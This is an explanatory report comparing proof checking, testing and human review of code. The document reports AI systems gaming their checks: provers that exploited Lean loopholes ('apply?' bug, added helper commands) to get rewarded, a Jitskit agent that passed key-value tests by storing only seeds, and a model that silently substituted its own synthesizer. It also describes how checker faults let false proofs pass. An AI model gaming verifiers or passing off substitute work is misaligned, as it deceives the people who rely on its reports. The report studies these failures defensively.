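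Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that Comparator, the tool the Lean manual recommends for untrusted proofs, did not protect against the fault by itself. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did check the invalid expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda wrongly approved the expression because of an unrelated fault, and so it also accepted Kumar's proof. Someone else had reported nanoda's fault, and its developer had fixed it, about a week before the report on Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

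Reading the theorem statement would not have exposed any of this, since nothing was wrong with it. People would be suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture, but not of a false theorem that some image decoder never crashes, because they expect decoders not to crash. A reviewer of the submission could have asked why an ordinary proof needed a metaprogram. A reviewer who reads the decoder's code doesn't depend on the kernel, and might find the bug that the false proof concealed.

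### More faults in the same summer

Kumar's proof was one of several attacks on Lean in 2026. Six days before the fault it exploited was fixed, Lean 4.32.1 repaired another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, exploiting Hulin's fault required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The fault did not affect Comparator.

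In September, version 4.34.0 fixed three more faults that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and chained those results together, so its result for one pair could depend on which pairs it had checked earlier. When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a logical statement, it also skipped a safeguard instead of rejecting the expression. The third fault was in the runtime, which counts the references a program holds to each object. A proof that pushed the 32-bit counter past its limit could corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free.

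Other checkers would have stopped some of these but not all. (Lean4lean is a checker written in Lean.)

| Fault | Fixed in Lean | What other checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz proof) | 4.32.2 | Up-to-date nanoda was safe; lean4lean shared the fault |
| Chained equalities | 4.34.0 | Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built |
| Skipped safeguard | 4.34.0 | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the Lean developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the fault |
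| Overflowing counter | 4.34.0 | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

According to Lean's notes for 4.34.0, all three September faults require deliberately constructed input and matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The faults therefore pose little danger to a developer who writes proofs by hand, but they matter to anyone who accepts unreviewed proofs from a language model.

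In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports a different kind of fault, which let Lean accept a few lines as a proof of the theorem. The article stresses that the fault was not in Lean's kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the result. For one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. If the function is used to extract a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Proving the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second by `native_decide` makes an empty text equal to a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.

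The fault affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix first appeared in the test release 4.34.0-rc1. The developers merged a repair for the associated memory error about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement itself within five days. Even before the fix, users could detect the trick by running the command that lists a theorem's axioms, which shows that the proof relies on the compiler. Trail of Bits came across the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

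### Authors that search for accepted proofs

Proof checkers were developed among users who mostly wanted to know whether their theorems were true. Such users have a reason to report a fault they find in the checker, because a false theorem is of no use to them. But training a language model to get proofs accepted can reward it for exploiting the fault, just as it can reward it for weakening a statement.

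A model can also exploit the same fault in a checker repeatedly. Suppose developers submit 1,000 correct programs and 1,000 faulty ones to a model that can find genuine proofs for 900 of the correct ones. With a sound checker, only those 900 pass. If the model learns a way to prove a contradiction, it can get all 2,000 programs accepted, and passing the checker no longer helps distinguish correct programs from faulty ones.

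Models have already learned tricks of this kind. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's front end allowed a search command called `apply?` to report success when no complete proof had passed the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three claimed solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, that depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines a proof by the smaller version of that model. To a person skimming it, the proof looks like a normal induction, with a base case and an inductive step, but the inductive step tries several tactics that fail and then falls back on `apply?`.

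*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes another prover, whose developers caught the problem during training. Their checks allowed a model to add its own commands and helper definitions around the target theorem, and the model learned to cheat by doing so. The developers wrote a tool that analyses the structure of each submission for such tricks, corrected the reward and resumed training from the 80th step. The cheating and corrected models then each wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems. The cheating model was good at satisfying the old checks, but the corrected model produced a higher share of valid proofs.

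*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* concludes that "provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." That may be too strong as a universal law, but it is a sensible assumption when designing a check. These two models got round the software surrounding the kernel, which is easier than getting the kernel itself to accept a false proof. People found the September kernel faults by setting models to look for them. Neither group of cases includes a faulty program deployed because of a false proof.

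The attacks also improve the checkers. Each repair removes a fault for everyone who updates, and the Lean project turns faults into public tests for all checkers. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* checks for the fault behind the Collatz proof. After the September reports, the developers added further checks, including one on the rules that the kernel generates for each new kind of data. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using patched versions, inspecting the list of axioms, and applying the strictest available checks both during and after training, so that the model is never rewarded for cheating.

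### What a second checker adds

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains in general terms why proof cannot simply eliminate the problem. A $\Sigma_1$ statement, such as "this theorem has a proof," claims that something exists, so producing one proof settles it. A $\Pi_1$ statement, such as "this program never does anything bad," is a claim about every possible run. One bad run refutes it, but no number of good runs establishes it. "The kernel never accepts an invalid proof" is also $\Pi_1$, because the kernel is itself a program.

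The paper lists three ways to support that claim: checking the proof again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in another theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. A proof that the kernel is correct would still depend on the theory in which it was written. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and this applies to Lean's logic. In practice, this limit matters less than ordinary programming mistakes, which caused all the Lean faults described above.

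An independent checker helps because an invalid proof has to pass both programs. This is a strong defence against accidental errors, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Lean4lean lost some of that independence because its code for handling new kinds of data is a port of the official kernel's, and it lacked the same check. Nanoda was written separately, but it has had faults of its own. According to Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, it once accepted a proof of a contradiction when a file supplied a wrong rule for reasoning about whole numbers. A checker with this fault compares the supplied rule with itself instead of with a rule it has built, so the two always match. A careful reader of the source could have noticed this mistake.

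The protection is weaker against an author that can try its proof on both checkers, as Kumar's proof showed. It is still worth having, because the attacker needs a fault in each checker, and fixing either fault defeats the proof. The defence works only if users keep both checkers up to date.

### Verified software written by people

The faults in lean-zip were outside the proved code, a pattern that predates AI-written proofs. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs it compiles. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation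 stages.

This result is most impressive for optimisation. A compiler's optimiser rearranges a program in ways that depend on many conditions, and a reviewer has to think of the one combination that breaks it. Tests of this kind have exposed many bugs in conventional compilers whose code experienced people had read. A reviewer who knows C well could find some of the front-end bugs but, judging by that record, would probably miss many.

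In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that each run on several computers cooperating over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused incorrect results.

All 16 faults were in the specifications, the verification tools, or the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The team found none in the verified protocols, although it spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the passage reporting this to a mailing list on system safety because a shorter extract had left a misleading impression. The headline about lean-zip invites much the same objection.

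Each of the three locations corresponds to a different failure:

- A bug in the shim layer breaks the third condition. The proof assumes that the shim delivers messages and stores data in a certain way, and the real code does something else.
- A bug in the specification usually breaks the second. Lecture notes from MIT, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention the question of whether a system promises to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a shop's computer orders 10 boxes, the reply gets lost, and the computer sends the order again. A specification without that promise allows the supplier to send 20.
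- A bug in the tools, or in how people run them, can mean that there is no valid proof at all. The theorem may then be false, as with a fault in Lean's kernel.

Reviewers could have caught many of these faults, since Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs through code review and testing. Those researchers had months, however, and knew which parts no proof covered. An ordinary reviewer with an hour could still start with the unverified code and the assumptions that the proofs make about it. CC expects attackers to do the same, because verifying one layer of a system pushes them towards the boundaries above and below it.

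People can also catch a weak specification by reading it, though it may take more than one look. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes an example from a theorem about data compression. The mathematicians wrote the main definitions and theorem statement in Lean and checked them by hand before an AI helped with the proof. When they came to a boundary case, they compared the statement with the mathematics and found that the AI had used a weaker condition than they intended, which Lean had accepted. They corrected it and completed the proof. A weakened postcondition for a program calls for the same kind of reading.

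### Why these reports don't give a failure rate

These cases are not enough to estimate how often verified software fails. The sixteen bugs came from three systems that are not a random sample, and a longer search might have found more. Publication also skews the evidence, because a bug in a "proved" program attracts attention, while fuzzing that finds nothing may never be written up. People report more faults when they search harder, so the cluster of Lean faults in the summer of 2026 may reflect models that are better at finding bugs more than any decline in the kernel's quality. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz fault, suggested that strong models explain why people found the Lean and nanoda faults so close together.

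The reports also over-represent some kinds of fault. Fuzzers are good at detecting crashes and memory errors, but they don't detect a specification fault such as sorting orders in a sequence the staff find useless. Users who encounter that kind of fault are more likely to complain to the supplier than to publish a report. Specification faults are therefore probably more common than these cases suggest.

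The Csmith tests are the closest to a fair comparison, because they used the same kind of random programs to test CompCert, which is verified, and unverified compilers. They are good evidence that proof removed a class of bugs that testing and review had left in other compilers. However, CompCert's specification, that the compiled program must behave as the source program does, was unusually easy to state.

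## Studies of people reviewing code

A careful reader could have found many of the faults that people later reported in verified software, such as lean-zip's failure to check the size stated in a ZIP file. To learn how often reviewers find such faults, some researchers plant faults in code, so that they know what there is to find, and then watch people read it. Others study decisions in real projects, where nobody has a complete list of the faults but the people deciding know what the software is for.

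### Reading code with planted faults

LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects. In a formal inspection, a team reads the code by a set procedure. Everyday code review is less formal and may well find fewer defects. Jones's figure also predates AI-written code, and recent experiments have examined how people react to a machine author more than how many defects they find.

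*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in autumn 2025 in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four short pieces of code. Three contained a total of eight planted bugs. The fourth, a noughts-and-crosses program that an AI had written, had none. A label gave the author's job title, either Level 1 or the much more senior Principal, and the commit message indicated whether the author had used AI. The researchers assigned both at random, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the job title or the AI disclosure.

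Butler and colleagues at first let participants choose whether to comment on the code. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the team began to require at least one, a rule that applied to 45% of the 1,788 reviews. The participants were not beginners, since just over half of them reviewed code at least once a day. But the study measured ratings and numbers of comments, not bugs found. A reviewer who left no comments may have missed the bug, or may have seen it and not bothered to report it in an exercise with no real software at stake.

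The statement about AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings or the number of comments. At least some participants noticed it, because 12% of the written feedback on code labelled as AI-assisted mentioned AI, compared with 3% for the rest. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast the lack of a detectable effect with a study by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools, so it may fade as more people use them.

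Participants rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it, so their ratings partly reflected their view of the engineer. The job title did not change how many comments they left, however, so the experiment doesn't show that they searched a senior engineer's code less thoroughly.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked while reviewing code. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of four Python files, averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the same passages to other participants without the label.

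Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points hardly changed. Short jumps usually go with detailed reading and long ones with skimming, so people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it in finer detail. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of these faults people found, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs, but that doesn't show that a label would help people find more.

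The label also included a prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. One prompt was about converting Celsius to Kelvin, but the function's description said Fahrenheit, and its last line rechecked a case that an earlier line had already handled. The function still returns the right numbers, so a proof that its output is correct would succeed, but a reader could notice that the description would mislead the next developer.

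### Whether an automated approval makes reviewers less careful

A "tests passed" or "verified" mark could make people read code less carefully, but whether it does still seems to be an open question. Butler and colleagues and Khojah and colleagues varied what reviewers knew about the code's author, not about earlier checks. To test the effect directly, researchers would give two groups the same faulty program and tell only one group that the program had passed its tests, or that a proof checker had accepted it.

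Some evidence suggests that automated feedback changes where people look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers used reviews written by a language model. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who build software with AI, describes a participant who decided against a careful review because a summary was confidently worded.

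Khojah and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but it leaves less attention for how the program works. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted a service that can run checks automatically on each change. With one large project excluded, reviewers paid much more attention to test code for a short time, and then their attention moved towards the program itself. Automation can therefore draw reviewers towards the tests or away from them, and neither result shows how many faults they missed.

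How much a loss of care would matter depends on the strength of the earlier check. As an illustration, suppose that a careful reader finds 60% of the remaining faults and a relaxed one finds 40%. Tests find 30%, the rough figure that LeadDev gives for most kinds of testing, and a proof exposes 85%, as in the invented example earlier. Starting from 1,000 faults:

| Earlier check | Left if nobody reads the code | Left after relaxed reading | Left after careful reading |
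|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Tests | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Proof | 150 | 90 | 60 |

If a careful reader relaxes because the code passed the tests, 420 faults remain, compared with 400 if nobody runs the tests and the reader stays careful. The proof still helps if nobody reads the code afterwards. But all faults are weighted equally in the table, however serious they are.

### Patches that passed the tests

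On an open-source project, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three projects to make that decision about 296 patches from AI agents.

The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. Its automatic grader runs tests to determine whether a patch is correct. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The grader had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31 to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches, and found that it had done so for only one of 27 issues.

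The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They couldn't run the tests, but METR told them the patches had passed. It also asked them not to require patches to include tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers. To measure this, METR resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge 20 of them, the adjusted merge rate is 20% ÷ 0.68 ≈ 29%, roughly half of the 60% that passed.

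The maintainers' rejections of human patches were mostly close calls. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. When METR counted AI patches as successes if they were more than 80% of the way there, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. A weakness of the adjustment is that it assumes maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that were already in their projects.

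METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection:

| Reason for rejection | What was wrong | What might have caught it before review |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch didn't fix the issue, or had bugs | Better tests, or a proof against a faithful specification |
| Breaks other code | The patch damaged another part of the project | Tests or proofs that cover that part |
| Code quality | The patch was verbose or ignored the project's standards | For the most part, only a reader |

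The first two reasons concern wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors of this kind, not for style. Better tests would have exposed some of these errors. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, cite an audit of the same benchmark in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

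The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Someone who needs a single working program might reasonably accept a verbose patch that a maintainer who has to look after the code for years might reject.

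METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The issues were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison of test results with its own staff's reviews used 18 tasks with solutions of more than 500 lines, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

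The models in METR's study are now more than a year old. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades newer models on whether their work meets the standards for merging, using a method that builds on criteria written by open-source maintainers. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The criteria are demanding and the scores are not merge rates, but they suggest that even the best models still often produce work that a maintainer would send back. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that models have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints.

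### A database that did not store its data

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses that key to get the value back. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) retells a story from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made such a store roughly six times faster. The agent's version passed its tests but no longer stored the data.

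The original report is *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote. It presents Jitskit, a group of AI agents that design a store for one workload, then test and revise it over many rounds. The test data came from a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent detected this and wrote a program that stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client requested it. The recomputed values matched what the client had saved, so the program passed the tests.

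The trick saves a great deal of memory. One example workload in the paper has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The values alone would take up 25 gigabytes, so most of them would have to go on disk, which is much slower than memory. The seeds would take up 4 gigabytes.

No test revealed the problem. The speed jumped after about 12 rounds without progress, and a human reviewer who knew roughly how fast a store can be found the gain surprising and read the code. The part that handled reads contained a random-number generator, which does not belong there. If the trick had made the program only 10% faster, perhaps nobody would have read the code.

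Krentsel and colleagues, from the same group, say that the requirements never stated that the store must keep whatever values clients supply. They admit that it hadn't occurred to them to write this down. The example requirements in the original paper do say that a read returns the last value written, but the tests checked this only for predictable values. A proof could have caught the fault if the specification had said:

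> for every key k and every value v, if the last operation on k wrote v, then reading k returns v

The proof must cover "every value v". There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values, but a 16-byte seed can distinguish only 2¹²⁸ of them. Some different values must therefore share a seed, and the program can return only one of them, so no valid proof exists for a program that keeps only the seed.

A precondition that limited *v* to values the benchmark generates would let the faulty program pass. Requiring only that data survive a restart would not catch it either, because the program could save the seeds to disk and keep computing the values. Liu and colleagues recommend putting unpredictable data in the tests, along with checks such as restarting the store.

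Even the right specification would allow a subtler trick. A program could store only the seed when a value matches the benchmark's pattern and store the full value otherwise. It would return the right answer for every value, so a proof could succeed, and it would look very fast on the benchmark, but customers with ordinary data would get none of the extra speed. Somebody would have to read the code or measure it on different data to discover this.

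Jitskit produced another shortcut on a different workload. A store normally uses a hash function to spread keys over its slots, but the agent used the last few binary digits of each key instead. With eight slots, key 3 and key 11 both go into slot 3. The keys in the test data were closely spaced whole numbers, so they never collided. With most real data they would, and the store would return wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the same design would be legitimate if the customer's keys were also closely spaced and the written requirements specified this. A reviewer therefore needs to know which inputs to expect in order to tell an optimisation from a fault.

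A model can also substitute a different method when the task is too hard. Sam Aaron, a developer of music software, told LeadDev about asking a language model to make SuperCollider, an existing sound engine, run inside a web browser. Half an hour later, the model had produced a demo that played sound. But it had failed to get SuperCollider running and had written its own synthesizer instead, which listening to the demo would not have revealed.

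### How much code people can review

AI has increased the amount of code that developers have to review. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) cites an older finding by Bosu and Carver that developers spend more than six hours a week on code review. LeadDev reports that the number of pull requests at the software company Honeycomb roughly doubled in a year while the number of engineers grew by about 40%, which works out to about 43% more pull requests per engineer. If each took as long to review as before, a developer who spent six hours a week on review would now spend more than eight and a half.

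Honeycomb's security rules require a person to review every change, and a large backlog has built up. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and "start stamping [approving] everything". This evidence is anecdotal. *926 Steps, Two Lobotomies, and Zero Nudges* (Schwartz, 2026) mentions a Harvard study of 718 companies in which AI agents wrote 30% more code but the companies completed no more tasks, because review times rose by 49%. That figure is second-hand and deserves caution.

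Khojah and colleagues' experiment allowed ten minutes for 77 lines, or roughly 460 lines an hour, although this was a time limit and not a measured reading speed. At that pace, a developer who spends the usual six hours a week reviewing code could read about 2,800 lines. The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model behind the Signal proofs would take 56 hours, or more than nine weeks of reviewing time, and formal specifications are probably slower to read than short Python files.

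Automated reviewers don't necessarily help pull requests close faster. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which closing took longer on average. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones.

Reviewers also have to choose what to read. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, they started with the program rather than its tests about 74% of the time, and were more likely to overlook the tests when the program change was large. Overlooking the tests is particularly risky when the same model wrote them and the program.

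Project records can't show how often people merge an agent's pull request without reading it, because someone who approves a change without a comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have read none of it. Comments also don't fully show which faults reviewers look for. Khojah and colleagues cite research by Beller and colleagues in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review affected what the program did. The rest concerned things like structure and documentation, which help the next developer but seldom appear in a specification.

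Fong-Jones also warns that code may reach customers when neither its nominal author nor its reviewer understands it. Some teams at Honeycomb now sit together to direct the AI, so that several people follow the work as it happens. This satisfies the rule about human review and spreads knowledge of the code, but it occupies several engineers at once, and Honeycomb has found that it works best on new projects.

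Krentsel and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the risk, with automated checks for routine changes and more human attention for changes that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. But routine changes can be hard to recognise. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* lists faults that did not show up in a working demo and were caught only by participants who had set aside time to read the code. In one case, a bug fix had silently turned off the program's checks on its input.

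## Comparisons of reading, testing and proving on the same faults

Few researchers have applied more than one check to the same faults, although only such a comparison shows directly whether the checks miss different faults. Experiments with people have compared reading code with testing it. Studies that include proofs are recent, and in most of them a language model does the reading.

### Programmers who read and programmers who tested

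Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which a journal published in 1987, had 74 people look for 34 faults in four small programs. These were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list utilities and a database of references. Thirty-two participants were professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, with ten years' experience on average, and 42 were advanced students. Everyone used three techniques, each on a different program:

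- In code reading, participants worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into an account of the whole, and compared it with a written description of what the program should do.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the written description, including values at the boundaries, and ran the program on them.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs by studying the source code until the tests executed every statement. Only then did they receive the written description, so that they could judge the outputs.

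Among the professionals, readers found on average 1.24 more faults per program than testers (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and about 1.5 more per hour, even though the professionals had more experience with functional testing and the source code had no comments. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while the other group showed no detectable difference.

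The techniques also had different strengths:

| Type of fault | Example | Who found more |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The code assumes that another routine has filled an array with blanks | Readers, compared with both kinds of tester |
| Control | An "if" statement has the wrong condition | Functional testers, compared with both other groups |
| Initialisation | A variable starts with the wrong value | Readers and functional testers, compared with structural testers |
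| Computation | A formula adds where it should subtract | Readers, compared with structural testers |
| Data | The code miscalculates the position of the last element | No detectable difference |

Structural testers were also worse at finding omissions, such as a missing assignment, and 44% of them found none. Executing every statement in a program doesn't ensure that a test will reveal one the programmer forgot to write.

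Testing also depended on human judgement, because testers had to recognise wrong output, and they reported only 70.3% of the faults visible in theirs. Afterwards, the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found. Readers' estimates correlated closely with their actual results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no detectable relation to theirs.

Participants in the experiment read code by working out what it computed and comparing that with a description, which is closer to an informal proof than to everyday code review, though nobody wrote a formal proof. Basili and Selby left out faults in the descriptions, so their result doesn't show how well readers notice errors in a specification. The text formatter illustrates why people came to want proof checkers. Naur wrote the original in 1969 using techniques of program proof, and the version in the experiment had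 nine faults, though some may have been introduced later.

LeadDev cites Capers Jones's figures that formal inspections find 60–65% of defects and most testing finds about 30%, but it doesn't explain how Jones gathered them. The figures also don't show how many defects both methods find. If inspection finds 60 of 100 defects and testing finds 30, anywhere from 10 to 40 can remain, depending on the overlap.

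Developers don't know the true total, but they can try to estimate it from the overlap. category.xyz repeats an argument based on the way biologists count frogs in a pond: catch and mark *n₁* frogs, release them, catch *n₂* more, and count the *m* that already have a mark. The estimate of the total is

> N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Multiplying the numbers of faults that two checks find, then dividing by the number they have in common, gives an estimate of the total. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and one check finds 60 and the other 30. If they have 18 in common, the estimate is 100, which is correct. If they have all 30 in common, the estimate is 60, which suggests that no faults remain when 40 do. The formula assumes that the two checks find faults independently, so it underestimates the total when both miss the same difficult faults.

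### Seven bugs planted in a Python interpreter

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem compared proof with random testing on the Python interpreter that Claude had written in Rust. They planted seven bugs in it. Random testing missed five, and the proof missed none.

Random testing is poor at finding bugs that only unusual input triggers. If one random program in ten million triggers a bug, the 1.7 million runs mentioned earlier would have only about a 16% chance of exposing it.

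A proof exposes a planted bug only if the bug leads to a result that the specification forbids, so seven out of seven means that the specification ruled out all seven bugs. This is good evidence that the specification was thorough, but the score can't be used as a detection rate for other programs. A theorem that only ruled out crashes would have missed any of the seven bugs that gave a wrong answer without crashing.

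Planting bugs also favours proof. Someone who plants a bug changes the code but not the specification, so the two disagree wherever the specification covers the changed behaviour. But a misunderstanding can affect both, as in the earlier example of Rust's rounding rule, where random testing against the real Python would probably do better than the proof.

### Four ways of finding logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, which automatic tools rarely detect. A logic bug breaks an invariant, an implicit rule about how a program should work. An oracle is a way to tell a wrong result from a right one. A crash is an oracle for almost any program, but a program with a logic bug usually keeps running and does the wrong thing.

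*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to find such bugs worked best. The two leading methods were agentic code review and informal correctness proofs. In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the program is correct, and any step it can't justify points to a possible bug.

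The test set was 21 logic bugs that developers had already patched. In blind trials, the model found 11 of them (52%) by code review and 8 (38%) by informal proof. With so few bugs, the difference could easily be chance. Faisal gives no rates for the other two methods and doesn't report how many bugs the leading two both found. Together, the leading two found between 11 and 19 of the 21 bugs.

When the researchers supplied the invariants that the code should satisfy, the model found all 21 by informal proof. This suggests that the main difficulty was knowing what to prove. But Faisal doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at the invariants, and that matters. For a chip that ran unverified firmware, the invariant might be "the chip runs firmware only after verifying it". Someone who has seen the patch can write that down easily, and it narrows the model's search. In a new project, somebody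 would have to think of it without knowing that the bug existed.

Claude's work on the Rust compiler started from an invariant that everybody already knew. Rust promises that code written without the keyword `unsafe` never touches invalid memory, and a part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces this. Claude tried to prove the promise and instead found several dozen ways to break it. One takes five lines:

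1. The program creates a two-dimensional array that holds a number in separately allocated memory.
2. It starts to take a reference to one element, for which it must first compute the second index.
3. The code that computes the index moves the inner array out and discards it, which frees the number's memory.
4. The reference now points to freed memory, but the borrow checker hasn't connected the two events, so the compiler accepts the program.

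The bug had been in the compiler since April 2019 and was still open on December 3, 2026. Miri, a tool that detects invalid uses of memory in Rust programs, flags the five lines, so developers already had a way to detect the fault. They lacked an input that would trigger it until the attempted proof produced one. People still had to confirm the example, so Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who isn't a Rust expert, asked developers who knew the language to check it before he filed the report.

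### The same design and code with and without a specification

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reported in May 2026 that language models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to build Rocq proofs about the same C++ code. The bug-by-bug results on category.xyz are more mixed than that summary.

Most of the bugs concern the rule that every transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fees. The network accepts transactions using balances that are a few blocks out of date. To keep this safe, each account normally holds back 10 MON, the blockchain's currency, for fees.

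| Bug | Review by a language model | How people or models found it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The design checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction can also drain other accounts | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it | People found it while writing a Rocq proof |
| For a few blocks after a user raised the reserve, the network could accept a transaction that couldn't pay its fee | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it; GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found it | Opus 4.6 found it when it attempted a proof, and Gemini when it read an old proof of another design |
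| The C++ code relied on a balance that a parallel transaction could change | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it repeatedly | A node on the test network crashed; Opus 4.8 later found the bug with a Rocq specification |
| The C++ code read past the end of one array into the next | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it, even with a hint | The team found it while proving the C++ code |

The array bug is hard to see because the two arrays are next to each other in memory. But the C++ standard forbids this way of reaching the second array, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. In a small example from category.xyz, a function stores 123 in the second array, overwrites it with 0 by writing past the end of the first, and then returns the value in the second array. When a common compiler optimised the code, it gave no warning, and the function returned 123 although the memory held 0.

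For the parallel-transaction bug, the team gave Opus 4.8 a Rocq specification and asked for a proof sketch. The model produced a bogus argument that the faulty code was correct. When asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, it found the bug without completing a proof. category.xyz now recommends writing the specification, asking for counterexamples, fixing what they reveal, and only then attempting a proof, because an agent may otherwise spend days trying to prove something false.

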